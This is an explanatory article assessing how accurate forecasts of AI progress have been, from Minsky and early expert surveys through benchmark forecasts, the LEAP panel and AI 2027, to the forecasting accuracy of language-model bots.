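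Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", which can't be proved wrong because it says only "may". He was more definite in 1967, when he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this should have happened by 1992 to 1997, and it didn't.

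Minsky's most notorious forecast comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted him as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The journalist, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor was fit to explore the moon. The quotation is therefore poor evidence of what experts believed.

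In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", which would set off such an explosion, in about 1994, give or take ten years. That was 16 years later than his first guess, and even 2004, the end of the new range, was too early.

### What other researchers expected

These quotations are famous because they are striking. Most early publications on AI gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who doubted rapid progress had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a type of computer that did not yet exist.

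The earliest known survey also found more cautious forecasts. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. About 27% expected a computer with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. (A later reprint gives lower percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people.) Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet proved wrong. The 50-year mark passed in 2022, so now only the 42% who gave later dates could still be right. The median answer, 20 to 50 years, was therefore also too early, though by much less than Simon's forecast. The poll did not measure how confident respondents were, and Michie admitted that an objective basis for such forecasts was "lacking at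 present".

After the disappointments of the early 1970s, researchers became wary of naming dates. Muehlhauser found only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated computing power to the level of a human brain, much as Cotra's biological anchors did later. In 2006, organizers of a conference for the field's 50th anniversary asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people who voted, 50 said it would take more than 50 years and another 50 said never. Only nine expected it within 25 years, contrary to the old joke that AI experts always say "20 years".

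The inventor Ray Kurzweil was far more optimistic, and has long predicted that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses this as an example of a forecast that anyone can check as it stands. That seems too generous, because Turing tests vary in difficulty. A five-minute chat with casual judges is much easier than the two-hour examination in Metaculus's harder question. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the prediction as open and on track. If a machine passes in time, Kurzweil will have been right about the Turing test, but not necessarily about AGI.

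### Is AI always 20 years away?

Armstrong and Sotala tried to study such predictions systematically, using 257 made since 1950 that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the future of AI, had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the date given a 50% chance, or the median expert's date if the source was a survey. A poll of dozens of researchers therefore counted as much as one journalist's remark. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence or a partial AI, he used that date unchanged.

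Of the 95 predictions, 34 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found the same peak among the predictions they labeled expert (21 of 62) and the rest (13 of 33), and concluded that experts and non-experts were indistinguishable. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. That similarity is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because only predictions with dates fairly soon after they were made could have failed by 2012, which ruled out any that looked a century ahead.

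They also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's life expectancy, so the data didn't support this idea.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column on how each prediction was made, where "expert authority" was one possible entry. Kurzweil and Good were in both groups, because they had given reasons for some predictions but not others. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter didn't. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake and noted that Grace could find it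 only because the data were public.

Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecaster's actual background:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, so the claim that experts predict the same dates as everyone else is wrong. The predictions do cluster, but most strongly among futurists and people committed to building AGI, and much less among ordinary AI researchers. Forecasters also still disagree enormously. These data could not settle whether experts are more accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

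The collection isn't a fair sample of opinion either. In a version with 65 individual forecasts, Muehlhauser traced 46 to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and one blogger's interviews. Only five came from the early scientists, too few to establish how experts tend to err, let alone a correction for today's forecasts.

### Surveys from 2012 to 2019

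A survey avoids some of this bias because the organizers choose whom to ask. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 answers. They asked when a machine would be able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary worker. This is a lower bar than the AI Impacts survey's HLMI, which covers every task. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. These medians exclude people who answered "never", as 28 did for the 90% date.

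The choice of groups mattered a lot. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended AGI conferences in Oxford. The response rate was 65% among participants in those conferences, compared with 10% among members of a Greek professional association. The conference group's median was 2040, the same as the whole sample's, while the other three groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the respondents were leading AI experts.

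Larger surveys soon gave later dates. The 2016 AI Impacts survey had a median of 2061 for HLMI, Walsh's AI experts gave the same year for a similar milestone, and the researchers surveyed in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave 2060. None of these dates has arrived, but Grace and colleagues found a median of 2047 in the 2023 wave of the AI Impacts survey. This suggests that researchers had come to see the dates given in the 2010s as too late, whereas Good had to correct his forecast to a later date.

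The pattern of the 2016 answers also gives some reason to doubt that they reflected expertise. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no detectable difference to the forecasts.

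### The narrow milestones of 2016

The same survey is unusually useful for checking accuracy because it also covered 32 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) scored the answers in February 2023 and judged that 10 of the tasks had become feasible, compared with the roughly nine that the surveyed researchers had expected.

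Their Brier score was 0.21. If they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times as soon, they would have scored worse. Levermore concludes that they did fairly well. However, someone who gave every task the same 28% chance, which is nine in 32, would have scored 0.22. The researchers were good at predicting how many tasks AI would master, but their score is hardly any evidence that they knew which ones. (Levermore's method was somewhat harsh on them, since he usually rounded their probabilities down.)

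The median years below come from Grace and colleagues. For tasks Levermore marked unmet, the last column is a rough judgment based on later events.

| Task | Median year | February 2023 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new *Angry Birds* levels | 2019 | Unmet | Late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Unmet | Late |
| Beat the best *StarCraft 2* players | 2022 | Unmet | Late |
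| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Unmet | Probably about on time |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 2024 | Met | Early |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Met | Early |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | Met | Early |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Unmet | Probably early |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2028 | Met | Early |
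| Beat the best Go players after no more practice than they had | 2034 | Unmet | Open |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Unmet | Probably very early |

Even good median dates pass without the event about half the time, so a late event doesn't in itself mean the forecast was mistaken. But Levermore found a pattern in the errors, with AI moving faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. For example, Erdil's date for robots that can fold laundry is 2027, five years after the survey's median.

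The largest error is probably in mathematics. The researchers expected AI to need until 2050 to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, according to AI Forecast Ledger. The Putnam draws on university mathematics, but 2050 now looks far too late.

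For Go, the researchers were forecasting a system that could beat one of the world's best players after about as many games as a human plays, perhaps 50,000. DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol two months before the survey, but it had needed a hundred million games. The forecast date depends on how the question was asked. Researchers who named years put the milestone in late 2024, while the combined answers put it in 2034, so it is either overdue or seven years away.

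Other tasks are hard to score even with a description. An essay had to "pass plagiarism detectors", which in 2016 meant software that looked for copied text. If the phrase now includes software that looks for AI writing, the answer may change. One Atari milestone required AI to outperform professional game testers on every game. *Atari early*, a post from AI Impacts, counts this as achieved well before its median forecast of 2026, but Levermore marked it unmet in 2023. Levermore also left out GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following month, and explains in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that including it would have broken his rules. That omission alone may explain why he marked the translation and essay tasks unmet.

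### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage.

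Those numbers show that the advice was wrong, but they don't test the claim about deep learning. Hinton made a forecast about capability and drew a conclusion about employment from it. Software could become better than radiologists at reading a particular kind of scan while hospitals still needed more radiologists, because doctors order more scans or because the job includes much besides reading images. The Ledger also confuses capability with employment when it grades the forecast by headcount. Scoring the capability claim would require a type of scan, a measure of accuracy and a comparison group of radiologists, none of which Hinton specified.

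## How accurate were forecasts of AI progress made since 2020?

Since 2020, forecasters have mostly predicted benchmark scores, which anyone can look up, so their forecasts are far easier to check than Hinton's claim about radiologists. They have usually underestimated how fast AI would progress, sometimes by years. They were more accurate about how much people would use AI at work. The heads of AI companies have tended to overestimate the pace of progress.

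### Exams and olympiads, 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on several benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of high-school contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For June 2022 the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the best models reached 50.3% and 67.5%. They had not expected AI to get half of the MATH problems right until about 2025.

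People who forecast after that surprise did much better. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) opened days later, on 4 July 2022. The crowd's median forecast for 2023 was 76.3%, with half its probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was 69.6%, so this time the forecast was slightly too high.

MATH and MMLU also featured in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI and climate between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened on four AI questions, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and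 wrong*. (QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages.)

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. But the same people overestimated green technology. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So their low AI forecasts don't seem to come from general caution about new technology.

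Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individually, they failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, did expect the olympiad result. AI Forecast Ledger counts his forecast as correct because he had bet Paul Christiano that AI would win gold by 2025. Christiano's forecast of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is now among the most aggressive.

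### The 2025 survey by AI Digest

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast that year's progress, and 421 people answered. They were mostly junior and unusually confident about AI, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains. Half expected HLMI by 2030, against 2047 for the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. Their median forecasts for the end of the year were fairly good:

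| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

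Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Judging by the few dozen explanations people left, some didn't extrapolate the trend at all, and others thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a test of hacking. Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified, partly because they expected companies to train their models specifically for that test. A few people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which is roughly the highest score the test allows.

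Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, but a different crowd greatly overestimated progress on FrontierMath. On Metaculus' question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), 15 forecasters had a median forecast of 65.7% in February 2025 and put three quarters of their probability above 52%. OpenAI had recently announced o3, a model that raised the record from 2% to 24%, and the forecasters may have expected more jumps of that size.

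The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models in 2025. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Most of the error comes from the 30% forecast, which was low because respondents didn't expect models to give amateurs much help making biological weapons.

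Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421, but by 2026 she too was writing that she had underestimated AI.

### LEAP's first results

LEAP began in June 2025 and most of its questions are about 2030 or later, but AI has already reached several of the levels the panel forecast. Todd, a member of the panel and a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored some of these forecasts in October 2026. The table shows his results beside the institute's figures. A blank means no figure is available.

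| Question | Asked | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2030 | 2025 | 75% | | 50% | 94%, September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Late 2025 | 14% | | | At least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2030 | Late 2025 | 33% | | | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours, May 2026 |
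| Work hours assisted by AI, 2030 | 2025 | 18% | | 10% | 5.7%, end of 2025 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | | | $90 billion | | $100 billion, July 2026 |

Forecasters most clearly underestimated progress on FrontierMath. The highest score was 19% when the panel answered, and Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030. AI passed 90% four years before then. Todd was more optimistic than most, forecasting scores of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but AI passed his 2026 figure in 2025.

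Published scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, differ. Todd says that AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on problems from the third quarter of 2025. Both may be right, because the test's problems change over time. The gap could also be due to chance. According to a comment under the institute's post, the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 53% would mean eight. A model that solves a third of such problems in the long run would solve between two and eight of them on 95% of sets that size.

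The experts' forecast for 2026 was too low on either figure. When they answered, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and the experts' median forecast of 14% amounts to about two. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher, even if models do worse on later sets. The experts' 2030 forecast has therefore come true about five years early.

The 80% time horizon reached 3.1 hours in May according to the Forecasting Research Institute, or in April according to Todd. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and just below the experts' median. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

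Panelists' forecast for workplace use of AI was also too low, but probably only because the survey gave them a starting value that was too low. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the real figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues mention that the survey showed panelists a value of 2% for November 2024, which a newer version of the underlying research raised to about 4.1%. Panelists had therefore expected use to double in a year. If the new figures are comparable, it grew by about 40%, so they overestimated the growth. Use would have to grow by about 26% a year from 5.7% to reach the 18% that experts forecast for the end of 2030.

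Todd counts three of his own panel forecasts as within his stated range and two as far too slow. He also concludes that superforecasters underestimated AI the most, which fits the 2022 tournament but was no longer true on every question by spring 2026. Superforecasters then expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. When asked again after nine months how important AI would be by 2040, superforecasters raised their ratings by 0.39 levels on a scale of technologies, and experts raised theirs by 0.20.

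### A famous problem in mathematics

Researchers gave AI Impacts a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. That forecast came into doubt within two years, when OpenAI said in September 2026 that one of its models had solved one of the seven Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. If the researchers had thought the chance was the same every year, their median would have implied only about a 4% chance of a solution by that date.

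On 24 October Todd wrote that nobody had formally validated the proof and that doing so could take several years. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and the only prize awarded so far took over seven years. The Riemann hypothesis is also a Millennium problem, so if the proof of it that Levent Alpöge prepared with Claude is correct, the survey's date of 2054 was far too late even if OpenAI's proof is wrong.

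LEAP's experts came only slightly closer. They gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% for 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". Some panelists with low forecasts cited the Clay Institute's waiting period, which they said made 2027 and 2030 nearly impossible. They were forecasting how long recognition would take as much as what AI could do, and they may still be right if the question is read that way.

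Demis Hassabis said in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and that the result would be public in "a year or year and a half". Many panelists with high forecasts cited him. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed the remark, and one cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. If OpenAI's proof holds, Hassabis was wrong about which company would solve the problem but only a few months off on the date.

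### The grading of *AI 2027*

A scenario is harder to grade than a single-number forecast. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has since compared it with events several times. For each quantity in the scenario, the group divides the time the scenario took to reach today's level by the time it actually took. For example, if a score reached 80% in the scenario in April 2026, a year after publication, and in reality four months later, progress took 16 months instead of 12, so its pace was 75% of the scenario's. The group then combines these ratios over all the quantities.

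The group's first grading gave about 65%, a later one about 75%, and the August 2026 update about 70% to 90%, depending on which quantities are included and how they are averaged. These numbers don't prove that progress sped up, because the August update also changed the method. The group dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and separated the speed-up of research inside AI companies from the speed-up elsewhere. It also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping programmers at the start of the scenario, which makes the pace on that measure look slower.

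The scenario's authors grade their own predictions, so they decide which ones count and how to read the vague ones. They do report failures. The scenario had China's government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened, and AI companies having much better security than they do. Its largest numerical error was about how much the American public would care about AI. Revenue was higher than the scenario predicted. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

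Even so, 70% to 90% is a good result for such an aggressive scenario, and Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. He adds that it described its authors' most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median forecast. The most important events it predicts are still to come, and it could be wrong about them even if it is right about 2026. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the group expects the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

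### What company leaders said about 2025

AI Forecast Ledger, published anonymously, lists three forecasts by company leaders for 2025 and marks all three as missed, though the forecasts were worded more vaguely than those verdicts suggest.

Elon Musk, the head of xAI, wrote in December 2024 that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass the intelligence of "any single human" by the end of 2025. No AI at that time could do everything the most capable person can, or run a shop at a profit. But the forecast is hard to score, because Musk gave no numerical probability and there is no agreed test of intelligence. In the same post, he put the probability that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%, which will be much easier to judge.

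Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The word "might" makes this forecast as hard to refute as Minsky's 1961 remark. By the end of the year, programmers were handing whole projects to agents, which is arguably what Altman meant by joining the workforce, but there was no sign that the output of companies in general had materially changed.

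Dario Amodei's forecast was the most precise. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. He didn't say whose code he meant, but the forecast clearly failed if he meant code written by programmers everywhere. One LEAP panelist, who called it "a fantastic dud", remembered it as being about the whole United States.

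Todd judges company leaders much less harshly than the Ledger does. He thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. The two judgments are compatible, because the Ledger records whether something happened by the deadline and Todd looks at how late it was. The Ledger also selects "the loudest" predictions, so its record of one hit in five is little evidence of how accurate the same people's less dramatic predictions are.

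Their bigger forecasts have not yet been resolved. For example, Amodei predicted AI that surpasses nearly everyone, and Altman predicted AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

People in less senior industry jobs may not share these views. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reports that the industry group's forecasts hardly differed from those of economists, academics or policy researchers. But only 20 of the 76 people in that group worked at one of five leading AI companies, which is too few to show what staff at those companies think.

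### Test scores against jobs and growth

Todd and most of the LEAP panel correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. This was an easy forecast, because the economy usually changes little over a year or two. It is too early to judge the harder forecasts. LEAP's median expert expects the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

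The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Some of the respondents with the highest forecasts had expected AI to cause noticeable job losses.

Revenue was an exception to the pattern, as the same respondents underestimated it despite being more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth to that figure gives a forecast of about $22 billion, which is still much too low.

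AI companies' revenue can grow fast while the economy stays unchanged. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July 2026 is about a third of 1% of American GDP, and some of it came from other countries. Companies may also be paying for tools that they haven't yet learned to use well. Anyone forecasting AGI has to decide which kind of evidence to trust. Epoch AI rightly points out that RE-Bench, one of the benchmarks in this survey, was supposed to show how close AI is to doing AI research, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research on millions of lines of code.

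### Why the forecasts were slow

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. The first is that he often chose a number about halfway between two trends, because AI began to improve faster in 2024 and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Over two years, the time horizon grows by a factor of 11 if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 64 if it doubles every four. The halfway point on a log scale is 26, which is wrong by a factor of more than two whichever trend continues. It's still a reasonable median for someone who can't tell which will, as long as the stated range includes both 11 and 64.

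Expecting the older, slower pace is less reasonable once the new trend has lasted two years. In April 2026 the 80% horizon on METR's chart was 1.5 hours. The LEAP experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year implies one doubling every seven months, almost exactly the pace METR had published a year earlier for its 50% horizon. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of 6.

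His second mistake was to treat points on a benchmark as equal steps. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, with the ratio of solved to unsolved problems (the odds) growing at a steady rate. Doubling the odds takes a score from 2% to 4%, from 10% to 18%, from 50% to 67% or from 90% to 95%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points next time will guess too low.

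On FrontierMath, extrapolating the odds (the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved) came much closer to the actual score than extrapolating the score in a straight line. The record score rose from 2% at the end of 2024 to 19% roughly eight months later, when LEAP asked about it. A straight line through those points gives about 47% for September 2026, another 13 months on. The odds rose from 0.020 to 0.235 over the same eight months, a factor of 11.5. At that rate they would have reached about 12.4 by September 2026, which corresponds to a score of 93%. The actual score was 94%.

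The match is partly luck, and the right curve is easier to choose in hindsight. A forecaster who started from o3's 24% instead of the 2% before it would have seen no progress by the summer of 2025. The S-curve also doesn't show where a score will level off. The AI Digest respondents who expected 88% on SWE-Bench Verified were partly relying on the steep middle of the curve, and their forecast was too high.

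The low forecasts for the Millennium problems need a different explanation, because there was no score to extrapolate. Todd and many LEAP panelists had assumed that solving hard problems with known answers was a long way from having new ideas. One panelist, a mathematician, wrote that current AI could get new results only by applying known techniques, and that these results "would be very easy for top working mathematicians". Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, a forecast that Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

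### How much does a good record on 2026 say about 2035?

Questions about AI progress are highly correlated, so a run of good forecasts is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. On the tournament's olympiad question, the experts assigned 3.7 times as much probability to the actual outcome as the superforecasters did. The ratios for the other three AI outcomes are between 2.2 and 3.5, and multiplying all four gives about 65. That would be strong evidence that the experts' view of AI was better if the questions were independent. But if all four depended on whether language models would improve quickly, they should count as one question, with a ratio of about 3. The appropriate ratio is probably much closer to 3, because the same few models made progress on all four.

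Organizers also choose questions about results that a computer can grade within a year or two, so hardly any of the resolved questions cover the hard-to-grade work that AGI tests such as LEAP's include.

Two of the exercises directly tested whether accuracy was linked to views about the long run. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others and were slightly less accurate overall, though the difference in accuracy could easily be chance. Epoch AI suggests an explanation: Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree by years about when AGI will arrive mainly because they disagree about what benchmarks mean, so a benchmark score can't settle their disagreement. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and estimates of existential risk by 2100. Those estimates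 concern disasters, not AGI dates, so the finding is only indirect evidence about forecasts of AGI by 2035.

Whether to shorten the long-range forecasts because earlier ones underestimated progress depends on which past question AGI resembles. LEAP's experts expected FrontierMath to take more than five years to reach 75%, and it took about one. If their wait for AGI, with a median of 2050, were too long by the same factor, AGI would arrive in about 2031. If AGI is more like workplace use of AI, which grew more slowly than the panel expected, there is no reason to bring the date forward. Todd's rule, which multiplies company leaders' timelines by one to three, also gives a wide range. Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years, which under the rule means anywhere from autumn 2028 to autumn 2035.

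The tournament's only question about AGI itself, which will resolve in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given that outcome only slightly more probability, 99% to the experts' 91%, which would be almost no evidence about who is right on 2035.

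## How good are language models at forecasting in general?

Nobody can check a model's forecast of AGI yet, but language models have forecast thousands of other events whose outcomes are now known. On questions about the next few months, the best systems built on language models do about as well as the best human forecasters. These systems are more elaborate than a chatbot answering from memory. They are also too new for anyone to have tested them properly on events several years away.

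### From a question to a probability

A forecasting system starts with a question that has a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer, then searches for evidence. For example, in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave each model summaries of 30 news articles per question, going back as far as 60 days before the question opened.

Next, the model reasons about the question. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells the model to write down how much time is left, what the outcome will be if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. Metaculus also tells the model to favor the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". The model then gives a probability.

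A language model's answer to the same question varies from one attempt to the next, so a forecasting system usually makes several attempts and combines them. If five attempts give 8%, 10%, 12%, 15% and 40%, the mean is 17% but the median is 12%, because one extreme answer has little effect on the median.

Some developers recalibrate the forecasts as a last step, to correct a system whose past forecasts were too close to 50% or too far from it. A common method, Platt scaling, raises the odds to a power and multiplies the result by a constant. The developer fits both numbers to old questions. With a power of 1.5 and a constant of 1, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (8 to 1), and 20% becomes 11%.

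A scaffold is the program that runs the model through these steps. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blogger tries out a scaffold from the startup FutureSearch. He asked it how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents, which are copies of the model that each work on part of the task. After five minutes it answered 7%.

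Scaffolds seem to matter more than they used to. Metaculus enters dozens of simple bots in its tournaments, all using the same prompt with different models, and one of them came first in early 2025. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of them made the top ten. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concludes that scaffolding makes a much larger difference when everyone uses frontier models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, ordinary ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized systems, so a tournament result doesn't show how well a chatbot answers a one-line question.

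### Accuracy from 2023 to 2026

The first studies tested models that companies have long since replaced. According to *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), Schoenegger and Park found in 2023 that GPT-4 was not significantly more accurate than answering 50% every time. A year later, Halawi and colleagues added news search and structured reasoning, and their system came close to the accuracy of a human crowd. Another 2024 study combined the forecasts of twelve models and found that their combined accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a crowd of 925 people. As Lu points out, that study had only about 30 questions, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

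Lu tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. OpenAI's o3 had the best Brier score, 0.135, and GPT-4o mini the worst, 0.274, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The crowd in Halawi's study scored 0.149, though on different questions. A group of experts paid by Metaculus to answer some of Lu's questions was still significantly more accurate than the models.

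Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters on questions that haven't been resolved yet. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of top bots scored −20.0 against the professionals. The score is logarithmic, so this means the bots typically assigned the correct outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals did. In the tournament from January to April 2026, the bot team scored −1.25 on 99 questions, which raises that figure to about 99%. The 95% interval runs from −4.9 to 2.4, so either side may have been slightly better.

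This was much faster than Metaculus had expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would surpass its professional forecasters by mid-2027, but it based that projection on models with a standard prompt rather than on custom bots.

The near-tie depends on combining bots. Nine of the ten professionals individually scored higher than every bot, and the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professional team. Groups of two to ten bots did a little better, while larger groups did worse because they included weaker bots. The bot team was ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, but only 21 numerical questions count toward that comparison.

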